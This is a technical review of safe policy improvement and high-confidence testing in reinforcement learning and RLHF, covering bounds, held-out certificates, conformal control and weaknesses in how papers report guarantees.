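F is the floor at the start of a run. A is the greedy policy's estimated advantage, averaged over the old policy's visits, and S is the spread of that estimated advantage across state-action pairs. D is the average summed difference between the two policies' action probabilities, and G is the average amount by which T_π f exceeds f at the start.

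The left-hand side compares the new policy's return with the floor, not with the old policy's return. Eshwar and colleagues say they would have preferred to compare it with the old return, but that with function approximation the old return is known only approximately. Suppose the old policy's return is 8, its floor is 5, γ = 0.95, A = 0.1, D = S = 1 and G = 0. The best α is about 0.5%, which guarantees a return of at least 5.005 for the new policy. The return could therefore fall by almost 3. When the values are exact, the floor equals the old return and the bound becomes the one Metelli and colleagues proved for the tabular case.

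The paper also proves that CRPI's policies approach the best policy, up to a bounded loss. The proof assumes that some permitted function always lies within ε of the true values, and that every policy spends at least a share Δ of its time on each pair the best policy visits. With γ = 0.95, rewards between 0 and 1, Δ = 1% and ε = 0.001, the bound is about 1,560, although the loss can never exceed 20.

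### The floor in a neural network

A deep version cannot check every pair, so Eshwar and colleagues turn the inequality into a penalty. For each recorded step, the network minimises

(f − y)² + λ × max(0, f − y),

where y is the usual Bellman target, computed with a delayed copy of the network. The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second adds a charge whenever the estimate is above the target. Every 10,000 training steps, the program doubles λ if fewer than 75% of recent samples satisfied the inequality, and halves it otherwise.

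The theorem requires 100% compliance, and violations add up over time. If f exceeds its Bellman update by 0.1 everywhere, it can exceed the true values by 0.1/(1−γ), or 10 at γ = 0.99. The delayed copy also weakens the test, because if the copy is 10 too high everywhere, the network can be 9.9 too high without penalty. The penalty applies only to the left-hand inequality, so this loss doesn't stop the floor from falling.

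An earlier deep version replaced the moving floor f_k with a fixed minimum value. *Reliable Policy Iteration* (Eshwar, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) tested that version on two balancing tasks, with networks of different sizes and ten training runs for each. The table shows average discounted returns at the end of training on cart-pole, where the maximum is about 99.3.

| Neurons per layer | RPI | PPO | DQN | Double DQN |
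|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.4 | 89.8 | 42.4 | 21.6 |
| 32 | 99.0 | 96.4 | 52.3 | 57.7 |
| 256 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 75.0 | 70.8 |

RPI was much more stable than DQN and Double DQN, especially with small networks, and about as good as PPO. Its advantage persisted when the researchers halved or doubled gravity or the masses and retrained the agents with the same settings. DQN's estimates often exceeded the highest possible return, while RPI's stayed below the measured returns.

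The paper concludes from this that the lower-bound property "holds true in this model-free deep RL setting", but the evidence is narrower than that. The curves average the estimates over runs and starting states, so they can hide an estimate that is too high for a particular state or action. TD3's estimates also stayed below its returns on the other task, an inverted pendulum. TD3 is a standard method with no such theorem, so low estimates alone don't show that the inequality holds.

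The newer version did better than DDPG, the algorithm it modifies, on simulated robots. On Walker2d, for example, its final average discounted return was 320, compared with 200 for DDPG. The paper's claim there is more cautious, that the estimates "mostly" stayed below the returns, with some small violations early in training.

### When the model and the policy change together

RPI assumes a fixed description of the state. An agent that learns from screen images usually has to learn that description too. It trains an encoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers called a latent state. It often also trains a world model, which predicts the reward and the next latent state. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) study two ways an apparently sensible update can do harm in this setting.

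In the first, the agent relies on the model in places it has hardly visited. Suppose the current policy almost never takes an action that leads to a dangerous region. The model's errors in that region barely affect its average loss, so it may predict a reward of 20 where the true reward is negative. A policy planned with the model then goes directly to that region.

In the second, the encoder merges states whose difference starts to matter when the policy changes. Suppose the agent reaches state X 90% of the time and state Y 10% of the time, and its usual action is worth the same in both. Giving X and Y the same latent state then does no harm. But suppose another action yields 2 in X and −20 in Y. The agent tries it occasionally, mostly in X, and finds it beneficial. Because X and Y share a latent state, switching to this action means taking it in both, which yields −0.2 on average.

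Delgrange and colleagues address both problems by limiting each update. For every state and action, the ratio of the new probability to the old one must satisfy

2 − C ≤ π′(a|s) / π(a|s) ≤ C,

with C between 1 and 2. This is PPO's clipping range for a clip width of C − 1, but as a strict limit.

By their convergence theorem, if the agent always moves to the best policy within these limits, its value never falls and approaches the optimum. The proof applies the theory in *Mirror Learning* and assumes finite state and action spaces, exact advantages, and sampling that reaches every state. The theorem therefore applies only to the tabular case, and the main result for continuous states is separate.

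### From model error to safe improvement

That result compares the gain predicted by the world model with the real gain:

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ J_model(π′) − J_model(π) − ζ,

where

ζ = H × loss × [ 1/(1/C − γ) + 1/(1−γ) ].

H is the average length of an episode, and the loss combines two average prediction errors, one for the reward and one for the next latent state. Both are averages over the old policy's own visits, which the agent can sample. This is a real advance on SPIBB, which needs counts for individual state-action pairs. The proof also shows where the conditions come from:

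1. The model's error in the new policy's value at one state is its one-step prediction error plus γ times the error at the next state.
2. The data contain the old policy's actions, and the new policy may take some of them up to C times as often. Averaged over the old policy's visits, the error e therefore satisfies e ≤ C × loss + γCe. This limits e only if γC is below 1.
3. Each episode restarts once, so the restart accounts for 1/H of all visits. The error there can be H times the average.
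4. Applying the bound to both the new policy and the old one gives the two terms in ζ.

Step 2 requires the ratio to stay below 1/γ in every state. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 1.0101, so the policy may change a 50:50 choice to at most 50.5:49.5. Tamar and colleagues needed the same limit for transition probabilities in worst-case planning.

With γ = 0.99, C = 1.005, episodes of 1,000 steps and a combined loss of 0.001, the first term in the brackets is about 199 and the second is 100, so ζ is about 299. If rewards are between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, and a policy this close to the old one can gain at most 25, so no predicted gain could offset the error. Even if the policy does not change, ζ is 200. Certifying any improvement would require a loss below about 0.00008.

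Even a combined loss of 0.001 is hard to achieve, because the theorem multiplies the error in the next latent state by K_R/(1 − γK_P). The constants K_R and K_P measure how quickly the model's expected reward and next state change between nearby latent states. If both are 1, the multiplier is 100 at γ = 0.99, and the error in the next latent state must be below 0.00001.

Another theorem, about the encoder, limits how much the values of two states under the new policy can differ if their latent states are close. The bound holds for most pairs of states that the old policy visits, and it is more useful because it does not depend on episode length. With γ, C and the loss as above, 95% of pairs with identical latent states have values within about 16 of each other. But the remaining 5% may include the rare state that causes harm. In the example with X and Y, that state made up a tenth of the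 visits. If it made up only 1%, every pair containing it could be among the exceptions.

### The Atari agent

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, is based on PPO. Delgrange and colleagues note that adding the model's prediction errors to PPO's objective as a separate loss would be unsafe, because training the encoder also changes the policy. They therefore subtract the prediction errors from the advantage of each action, inside the clipped part of the objective.

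Clipping still does not strictly enforce the ratio limit, and according to the paper, a strict limit is much harder to apply in practice. A clip width of 0.2, common in PPO, is compatible with the theorem only if γ is below 0.83, which corresponds to a planning horizon of about six steps. At γ = 0.99, the width would have to be below 0.0101.

The improvement theorem also assumes that the encoder stays fixed during a policy update, whereas DeepSPI trains the encoder, model and policy at the same time. Its training loss is also only an upper bound on the error in the theorem. The loss measures the average distance between the actual next latent state and one drawn from the model. Suppose the next state is X 70% of the time and Y 30% of the time, and the two are a distance of 1 apart. A perfect model has a loss of 0.42, while a model that always predicts X has a loss of 0.30. Minimising this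 loss can therefore lead to a wrong model when the environment is random.

In a small maze designed to test the problem of merged states, DeepSPI gave the two critical cells different latent states, as intended, and reached a return of about 8. PPO gave both cells the same latent state and reached about 4.8.

The main test used 57 Atari games, with a 30% chance at each step that the game would repeat the previous action. All agents used the default settings of CleanRL, a reinforcement learning library, except for how they collected data. DeepSPI's overall scores matched or exceeded those of PPO and of DeepMDP, an earlier method that adds the prediction errors as a separate loss. DeepSPI's model also predicted the next latent state more accurately than DeepMDP's.

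The abstract reports these results "while retaining theoretical guarantees". The scores are good evidence that the new objective helps agents learn, but the guarantee is about individual updates, and overall scores do not show how often an update made a policy worse. The paper says none of its guarantees apply to DeepMDP, because DeepMDP's losses can push the policy outside the permitted range. The same is true of DeepSPI as long as it relies on clipping.

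Delgrange and colleagues also tried a variant, DreamSPI, in which PPO learns from runs simulated by the world model. This is closer to the theorem, which concerns gains predicted by the model. DreamSPI made progress in several games, but its median score across all games was below those of PPO and DeepMDP. Delgrange and colleagues attribute this partly to the amount of data DreamSPI needs, since it can train the model only on fresh experience from the current policy.

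## Testing the learned policy on held-out data

DeepSPI's theorem has to account for the world model, the encoder and the size of each update. A different approach does not depend on how the agent learned. It tests the finished policy on data that played no part in the training, and keeps the old policy if the result is not good enough. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned this into an algorithm with four steps:

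1. Put a fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose one candidate policy, by any method.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's expected return that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Accept the candidate if the bound is at least the required return, usually the baseline's. Otherwise report "No Solution Found" and keep the baseline.

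The algorithm fails only if it accepts a candidate whose true return is below the required return. This can happen only if the lower bound exceeds the true return, which has probability at most δ. The guarantee holds whether the candidate is a table or a network with billions of parameters, even if its training diverged. Poor training does make the candidate likely to fail the test.

### Why the number of states drops out

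The test episodes usually come from the baseline, so the program has to reweight them. For an episode with return R, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it computes

X = R × Π_t π(a_t|s_t) / π_b(a_t|s_t),

where π is the candidate and π_b is the baseline. This is per-trajectory importance sampling. The probability of an episode is a product of action probabilities, which depend on the policy, and transition probabilities, which do not. Dividing one policy's product by the other's cancels the transition probabilities, so the program needs neither a model nor visit counts. The average of X is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's expected return. It also works when the agent sees only part of the state.

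If the candidate takes actions that the baseline never takes, the estimate is too low on average. This can make the test reject a good policy, but it does not help a bad one pass.

*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) proves a similar result for a finite set of candidate policies. The paper allows the learner to use world models, simulated runs or any kind of retraining, as long as the certificate uses only returns from real episodes. A two-policy example shows why the certificate must exclude simulated returns. If the policies are worth 0 and 1 and the model swaps these values, a scheme that accepts the model's predictions certifies the wrong policy without running any real episodes.

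### The price of old data

The test is cheap if the candidate itself can run. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent returns between 0 and 1 exceeds the true mean by more than

√( log(1/δ) / 2n )

with probability at most δ. For 1,000 fresh episodes and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.039. But running an untested policy is often exactly what the user wants to avoid.

With old data, Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. Suppose episodes last 50 steps, and at each step the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the candidate chooses them with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. The probability ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, so an episode's weight can reach 1.1^50, or about 117. The margin for 1,000 episodes is then about 4.5, even though returns cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.039 would take about 13.8 million episodes.

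Most of this margin pays for an event that practically never happens, since the baseline would produce the weight of 117 about once in 10^15 episodes. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, therefore cap each weighted return at a number c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the candidate's return:

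capped average − 7c log(2/δ) / (3(n−1)) − √( 2v log(2/δ) / n ),

where v is the variance of the capped values. The program chooses c using 5% of the test data and computes the bound from the rest. In the 50-step example, c = 5 brings the total margin down from 4.5 to roughly 0.12.

One experiment compared four bounds on a short version of mountain car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The data consisted of 100,000 episodes of up to 20 steps. Probability ratios of almost 3 per step, multiplied over 20 steps, could produce weights of more than a billion, but the largest weighted return in the data was about 316.

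| Method | 95% lower bound on the return |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Maurer and Pontil, using the variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson, using the whole distribution | 0.055 |
| Capped weights | 0.154 |
| Average weighted return, for comparison | 0.191 |

Capping helps most when episodes are short. In the 55:45 example, the variance of the weights over T steps is 1.01^T − 1, which is 0.64 for 50 steps, 144 for 500 and about 21,000 for 1,000. Occupancy ratios such as DualDICE's avoid this growth, but estimating them again requires assumptions about the function class.

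*High Confidence Policy Improvement* found certified improvements from 900 episodes on mountain car, where position and velocity are continuous. Keeping the candidate closer to the baseline reduced this to 400. SPIBB's theorem requires millions of visits to every state-action pair it may change, even on a 25-state grid. The difference is so large because SPIBB's proof covers every policy the algorithm might choose, while the held-out test evaluates only one.

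The main certificate in *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) bounds how much unsafe material the training set contains, but a policy trained on that set can still be unsafe. The paper therefore also runs each learned policy for 100 episodes and counts how many exceed the cost budget. If none do, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is 3%. This test requires interaction with the environment, which may not be possible in an offline problem.

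### What the test takes for granted

The proof treats each episode, however long, as one independent observation and assumes that the environment will stay as it was when the data were collected. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if the environment changes, as it does in advertising.

The baseline's action probabilities must also be known. If the records understate each probability by 2%, the weights after 50 steps are too high by a factor of 2.7, and a bad candidate may pass. This requirement is a serious obstacle for hospital records, which don't include the probabilities.

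The error limit δ holds for only one test per test set. If a team tests two bad candidates on the same episodes, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 2δ. With 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, the limit reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (ICML 2015) incorrectly stated that the chance of error over k rounds of improvement was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in the paper's errata.

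The paper's repeated experiments also added new episodes to the old test set after each policy change. Later candidates therefore depended partly on the data used to test them, and the proof covers this procedure only up to the first change. Bad policies still rarely passed the test. The error rate was below 0.6% on mountain car, compared with the permitted 5%, and zero on a small grid and an advertising task.

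### Approximate tests and corrupted records

Because the capped bound is cautious, Thomas and colleagues also tried Student's t-test and the bootstrap. The t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed, which is only approximately true for a finite sample. The bootstrap estimates the distribution by resampling the recorded values, so it cannot account for outcomes that the data do not contain. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use these methods "semi-safe". These algorithms need much less data than those that use the capped bound, and the bootstrap version improved the mountain-car policy after as few as 50 episodes.

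They checked the error rates on samples from a gamma distribution, reasoning that its upper tail resembles that of weighted returns. The t-test's error rate approached 5% from below, and the bootstrap's stayed around 5%. This is a mild test because extreme values are far rarer under a gamma distribution than they can be among products of many probability ratios.

Missing a rare large weight usually does no harm to a lower bound on the return, since it makes the estimate too low. For an upper bound on cost, the same error can make the bound far too low. Suppose an action always causes an accident, and the baseline takes it in 0.1% of episodes and the candidate in 10%. A test set of 1,000 baseline episodes has a 37% chance of containing no such action. Every weighted cost is then zero, and so is the upper limit from a t-test or an ordinary bootstrap. Giving each accident-free episode a return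 of 1 works much better here, because each recorded episode then has a weight of about 0.9, and the estimated accident-free rate is about 90%, which matches the candidate's true rate.

Even a statistically valid test can pass an unsafe policy if its data are faulty. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied what happens when some records in the test set are false, whether through malice or through errors such as a misread doctor's note. They found that a policy worse than the baseline could pass because of very few false records, in one case a single one, since one record with an extreme weight can dominate the average. Their remedy caps the weights at a level that depends on how many false records the user expects. This restores a guarantee if the user does not underestimate that number, but stricter caps also make good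 policies more likely to fail.

### Language models and learned cost scores

The same research group extended held-out testing to machine learning in general. The user defines a function g that measures unwanted behaviour, and the algorithm must ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the solution it returns satisfies g ≤ 0. Algorithms that meet this requirement are called Seldonian. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) cites the 2015 work as an early example. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes later extensions, including one for changing environments and one that combines several objectives with safe policy improvement.

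Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the approach to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give the responses that people prefer. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, uses one learned score for helpfulness, the reward, and another for harmfulness, the cost. It maximises the reward while trying to keep the expected cost at or below zero. The new method, HC-RLHF, adds a held-out test:

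1. Train the language model under a stricter limit, on the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, so that it is likely to pass.
2. Let it respond to held-out prompts and score the responses with the cost model.
3. Return the model only if the upper confidence limit on the expected cost is at most zero.

This test needs no importance weights. A language model can answer test prompts without anyone acting on the answers, so collecting fresh episodes is easy and safe, unlike testing a medical treatment on new patients.

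Chittepu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They measured the failure rate only for the smallest, Qwen2-1.5B, with δ = 0.1 and 1,000 training examples per trial. None of the 30 trials returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, there would be only a 4% chance of seeing no failures in 30 trials, so the result supports the guarantee. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

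Another experiment tested five cost limits, from 0 down to −12, with only one run per setting. Safe RLHF exceeded the limits of −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five.

HC-RLHF's proof uses a t-test, which is a reasonable approximation with thousands of prompts. Its weak point is the cost model, which is trained on pairs of responses. The model treats the probability that people judge the first response more harmful as a function of the difference between the two costs. Adding 10 to every cost changes none of these probabilities, so the comparisons cannot determine which cost should count as zero. Safe RLHF uses extra training terms to push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out but still uses zero as its main safety limit. Its certificate therefore shows that the average cost is below a particular number, but not that the responses are harmless.

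Even a cost model with a meaningful zero makes mistakes. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) had an expert check responses that two cost models had marked as safe. The expert found that 8 of the 94 responses marked safe by Safe RLHF's cost model were unsafe, as were 56 of the 898 marked safe by the paper's own model. Scoring more held-out data with the same cost model would not reveal these errors.

HC-RLHF also limits only the expected cost, which lets many harmless responses offset a few very harmful ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) argues that this often makes an expected-cost limit inadequate, and instead compares the whole cost distribution with a reference model's.

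GPT-4's ratings, which do not rely on HC-RLHF's cost model, provide some evidence that the method reduces harm. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. However, HC-RLHF's safety guarantee assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can weaken if people rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

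### Adjusting the policy until it passes

A held-out test can only accept or reject a candidate. Conformal methods, which use past errors to limit future ones without assuming a particular distribution, can also choose how far to move from the old policy. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy π₀ and a new policy π₁, and use a mixture that takes each action with probability proportional to

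min( π₁(a|x), β π₀(a|x) ),

where x is the prompt or other context. A small β gives the safe policy and a large β the new one. The safe policy's records determine β, whereas users of PPO choose the clipping width by hand.

The program raises β in steps and estimates the violation rate at each value by reweighting the records. Each estimate includes one imaginary record with the worst loss and the largest possible weight. The program stops when the estimate exceeds the user's tolerance α. Suppose there are 100 records with five violations, and α is 10%. When β is small, all weights are 1 and the estimate is (5 + 1)/101, or 5.9%. If a larger β doubles the weight of the violations while the total weight stays at 100, and the largest possible weight is 3, the estimate is (10 + 3)/103, or 12.6%. This exceeds α, so the program keeps the previous β.

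With exact weights, the theorem limits the expected loss to

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε is the expected relative change in β when one record is replaced. If α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.145. The abstract's statement that the method works "while provably enforcing the user's declared risk tolerance" leaves out this extra term. The exact weights are also too expensive to compute, so the code approximates them.

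The theorem makes no assumptions about how the new policy was trained, but its guarantee is weaker than the 2015 test's because it limits only the average loss over all the datasets one might have collected. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0, a procedure could meet this limit even if one dataset in ten led to a policy that always violates the constraint, provided the other nine led to perfectly safe policies. Prinster and colleagues say that such average guarantees suit decisions about a population better than decisions about an individual case.

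In one experiment, a small language model designed sequences that, like proteins, had to satisfy feasibility rules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals became infeasible. The method kept the infeasibility rate close to the chosen tolerance, and with tolerances above 0.6 the model found slightly better sequences than it did without control. Infeasibility rates that high are acceptable when a failure only wastes a measurement.

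*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) addresses harm to individuals in one-step treatment decisions. A treatment that helps 60% of people and harms the other 40% by the same amount still has a positive average effect, so an average can hide such harm. The paper's method limits the probability that a new person receives the treatment and does worse than they would have without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the method uses a cautious substitute. For randomised experiments with two possible outcomes, the guarantee holds for any sample size and any prediction model. If the treatment probabilities have to be estimated, it holds only approximately, in large samples.

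The limit applies to the whole population, so if it is 5% and the policy treats 10% of people, half of those treated could be harmed. Jin and Egami point out that treating a random 5% of people would also satisfy the limit, so they also judge the method by how much it improves outcomes.

### Certifying a long series of updates

A system that keeps improving itself needs many tests, and each could give a wrong result. Dividing the permitted error δ among them widens each test's margin surprisingly little. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), a method that lets a language model act only when it has certified the risk, makes period j's share of δ proportional to 1/j². With one test per period and δ = 0.05, the first share is 0.03 and the tenth is 0.0003. With 1,000 fresh episodes for each test, Hoeffding's margin rises only from 0.042 in the first period to 0.064 in the tenth.

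*SGM* (2025) uses an error budget to decide whether a self-improving system may adopt a change to itself. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) adds a correction for how an adopted change alters the conditions under which the agent is judged.

Using fresh data for every test can require a very large number of test items. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) studies language models that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts, and proves that one test set can serve many decisions if the program making the changes receives only a pass or fail result for each one. With at most 10 accepted changes in 300 attempts, there are at most 301^10 possible sequences of results, and the proof accounts for the chance of an error in any of them. For six task categories, an error of at most 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this requires about 13,800 test items per category, compared with about 713,000 if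 every decision used fresh items.

Small permitted losses can also add up. If each change is allowed to lower a category's score by 0.02 from the current version, 20 changes can lower it by 0.4, even if every test is correct. Hamm and Zhang prevent this by comparing every change with the original version or with the best score so far.

These guarantees also need a lot of data. In simulations with six categories and 100 fresh items in each, a change had to raise the average score by 0.19 to be certified, and only one change passed in 18,000 runs. Hamm and Zhang therefore used smaller, uncertified margins in their experiments with a 4-billion-parameter language model. In 13 of the 30 runs that checked only the average, the score in some category fell more than 0.2 below its starting level while the average rose. This happened in none of the 30 runs that compared each category with its starting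 or best level. In all 13 cases the score had recovered by the end of the run, so testing only the final prompt would have missed the drop.

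## How results come to be reported as guarantees

A held-out test protects users only if they keep the old policy whenever the new one fails the test. Researchers who compare algorithms usually want to know how well the new policy performs, whether or not it passed. They also tune settings, average over a few training runs and summarise the outcome in an abstract. These steps are ordinary, and papers often disclose them, but any of them can mean that a paper's theorem does not apply to its published score.

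### Scores for policies that failed the test

On the grid task, Laroche and colleagues compared SPIBB with two methods from Petrik and colleagues. One plans for the worst model in the uncertainty set. The other, reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP), subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions and then plans as usual. Both are supposed to finish with a safety test and return the baseline if the new policy fails. The new policies failed the test every time, and Laroche and colleagues say that they report those policies' scores anyway.

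Had the test been applied as intended, worst-case planning and RaMDP would both have returned the baseline policy, which scores 0.4. Without it, the worst 1% of worst-case planning runs scored too low to appear on the graph, while RaMDP was among the best methods on average. Scholl and colleagues later left worst-case planning out of their comparison, citing this study and one by Nadjahi and colleagues as evidence that it was not competitive.

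### Constants chosen for their results

RaMDP's good scores also depended on a penalty far below the theoretical one. For the grid, the theoretical penalty is roughly 100/√N, where N is the number of visits to the state-action pair. Laroche and colleagues tried 21 values for the numerator and reported results for the best, 0.003. At 0.004 the agent avoided the goal, and at 0.002 it behaved almost as if there were no penalty. The theoretical formula gives 0.003 only if δ is about 6.7 billion, which is impossible because δ is a probability.

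The same comparison included the held-out test from *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, with δ = 0.9, so its lower bound had a confidence of only 10%. Laroche and colleagues chose this value as the best compromise between average and worst-case performance. They also used a different acceptance rule, which considers eleven candidates, ranging from the new policy through mixtures to the baseline, and returns the one with the highest lower bound. This rule can choose a policy worse than the baseline even when both bounds are correct. For example, it would choose a candidate worth 0.38 with a lower bound of 0.36 over a baseline worth 0.40 with a lower bound of 0.35.

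Scholl and colleagues gave every method in their main comparison the settings that performed best in a grid search. SPIBB used thresholds of 10 and 7 visits. DUIPI subtracted 0.1 or 0.5 standard deviations from its estimates, which corresponds to 54% or 69% confidence if the errors are normally distributed. The Soft-SPIBB family used δ = 1, which corresponds to 0% confidence. Scholl and colleagues state that they optimised these settings only for performance, and they tested the safety bounds in a separate experiment. The table shows how the settings of their repaired method, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, differed between the two experiments on Wet Chicken.

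| | Performance comparison | Test of the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 1 | 0.01 |
| ε | 1 | 0.01 |
| Largest shortfall the theorem allows | 800 | 8 |
| Probability that the theorem holds, at least | 0% | 99% |
| Visits to each of two actions before the policy may switch completely | 45 | about 810,000 |

Returns in this task lie between 0 and 80, so they can never fall short by more than the permitted 800. The budget ε accounts for most of the difference between the two experiments. Raising δ from 0.05 to 1 lowers the uncertainty estimates by only a fifth, because δ appears inside a logarithm. A reader who knew only the algorithm's name could easily assume that the guarantee from one experiment applies to the scores from the other.

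### Tuning that an offline user cannot do

Both papers scored their grid searches on the policies' true performance. A hospital with a fixed set of records cannot do this, because it would have to try every candidate on patients. Suppose a method has eight plausible settings and only one produces a policy better than the baseline. The paper reports that one, but a user who must choose blindly gets a worse policy seven times out of eight. Laroche and colleagues reduce this problem for SPIBB itself by showing results over a range of thresholds.

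Most offline reinforcement learning papers report results for the best settings, according to *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023). *RAMBO-RL* (2022), which presents an offline method that trains against an adversarial model, describes choosing settings by online evaluation as the most common practice among similar methods. It also tests an offline rule that picks the setting whose value estimates are lowest and most stable at the end of training, but online tuning gave better results.

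Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) measured the accuracy of the value estimates produced by offline training in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 256 policies per task with three algorithms and compared each estimate with the policy's actual return. The estimates were too high on every task. On simulated humanoids, the algorithm that did nothing to keep its policy near the data appeared best but was actually the worst. Re-estimating each policy's value after training, with the policy held fixed, reduced the error and often let them choose a policy close to the best one available.

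That second estimate usually needs a neural network with its own settings, a problem Zhang and Jiang (2021) call a "chicken-and-egg situation" in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their selection method has no such settings and worked on Atari games, but for continuous actions they had to combine it with an ordinary value estimate. Ranking policies correctly is also easier than certifying one, since the best of eight candidates may still be worse than the baseline.

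*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) points out that a different online testing budget could change which algorithm looks best, and that papers do not report this. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) made the budget explicit in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*. They trained 20 policies per algorithm with settings drawn from a fixed range, then simulated a user who has eight of these policies and tests them one episode at a time.

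No algorithm did well on all nine datasets. Outside the simulated running tasks, MOPO and two related model-based methods, MOReL and COMBO, never ranked above sixth out of ten and did not beat plain imitation. More testing sometimes led to a worse choice of policy. On one Hopper dataset, some policies had a lower average return than their rivals but a higher best episode, so a single lucky episode could make them look better. Jackson and colleagues also note that earlier model-based methods copied the rule for ending an episode from the target simulator. For a walking robot, this gives the agent the exact positions that count as a fall, which an offline user may not know.

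### What a handful of runs can show

Deep reinforcement learning gives different results each time an algorithm is trained, and safety claims are often about the rare bad result. If one training run in twenty produces a dangerous policy, there is a 77% chance that five runs will produce none. It takes 59 runs without a failure to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%.

Even average scores need more runs than most papers provide. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that papers usually used three to ten runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small samples from these runs to see how much results like the published ones would vary. They concluded that measuring median scores precisely enough takes about 50 to 100 runs. It took 25 runs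 to show a defensible improvement when an algorithm was 25% better, and 100 runs when it was 10% better.

How a run is scored can affect the reported result more than the choice of algorithm. Some papers report the highest score reached during training instead of the final one. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER, an older algorithm, by the method used for the newer CURL, DER far exceeded CURL's published result. In a safety claim, reporting only the highest score also hides any dangerous policies the agent used before or after reaching it.

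Results also vary with the choice of dataset. Laroche and colleagues' ordinary DQN averaged 1.7 in a preliminary helicopter test on one dataset, but −0.5 in the main experiment with datasets of the same size. A paper based only on the first dataset would have overstated DQN's average score, although even on that dataset its policies varied widely with the random seed.

Confidence intervals help, but the choice of interval matters. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an interval that makes few assumptions about the data needed up to 1,000 runs to distinguish two algorithms, while a bootstrap interval needed 30. Some recent papers report intervals. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026), for example, gives the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations divided by the square root of the number of runs. This formula produces intervals that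 are too narrow for very small samples. With five runs, the multiplier should be about 2.78.

An interval around the mean also cannot establish that individual runs are safe. Suppose that four fifths of training runs produce a policy with a cost of 15 and the rest produce one with a cost of 45, under a limit of 25. With 500 runs, the 95% interval for the mean cost is about 20 to 22, which is below the limit, yet one policy in five violates it. Reporting the share of runs over the limit, with its own interval, would make these violations visible.

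### Stronger words than the settings support

A good result can also make a theorem seem to have predicted it. On random problems with a nearly optimal baseline, Laroche and colleagues describe a loss of half the gap between the baseline and the best policy as still a good result, and say the theory predicts it. In these problems the loss is at most about 0.03 on average. With 50 states, a threshold of 10 and δ = 0.05, the first term of SPIBB's bound is about 236, although no return exceeds 1. A bound that large is compatible with any possible loss, including the one observed.

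Abstracts and citations can then leave out important conditions, as DeepSPI's abstract and later citations of Soft-SPIBB did.

Several surveys grade such claims to try to make them comparable. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) distinguishes three levels: a method may encourage the system to satisfy a constraint, ensure that it does so with a stated probability, or guarantee it outright. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a similar scale and says that methods at the lowest level, with "soft" constraints, give no explicit safety guarantee. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts CPO in the soft group, although the CPO paper referred to guaranteed constraint satisfaction. For a mobile robot, a soft constraint limits the number of crashes per run, while a hard constraint forbids any crash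 into a pedestrian.

Hard constraints typically rely on a filter that checks each action before the robot carries it out. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) benchmarks several kinds, including those that move an unsafe action to a nearby safe one and those that substitute a fail-safe action. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), such a filter requires an accurate model of the system, a safe action that it can always find, and a tolerance for overcautious behaviour. The review recommends soft penalties during training and a hard filter in operation.

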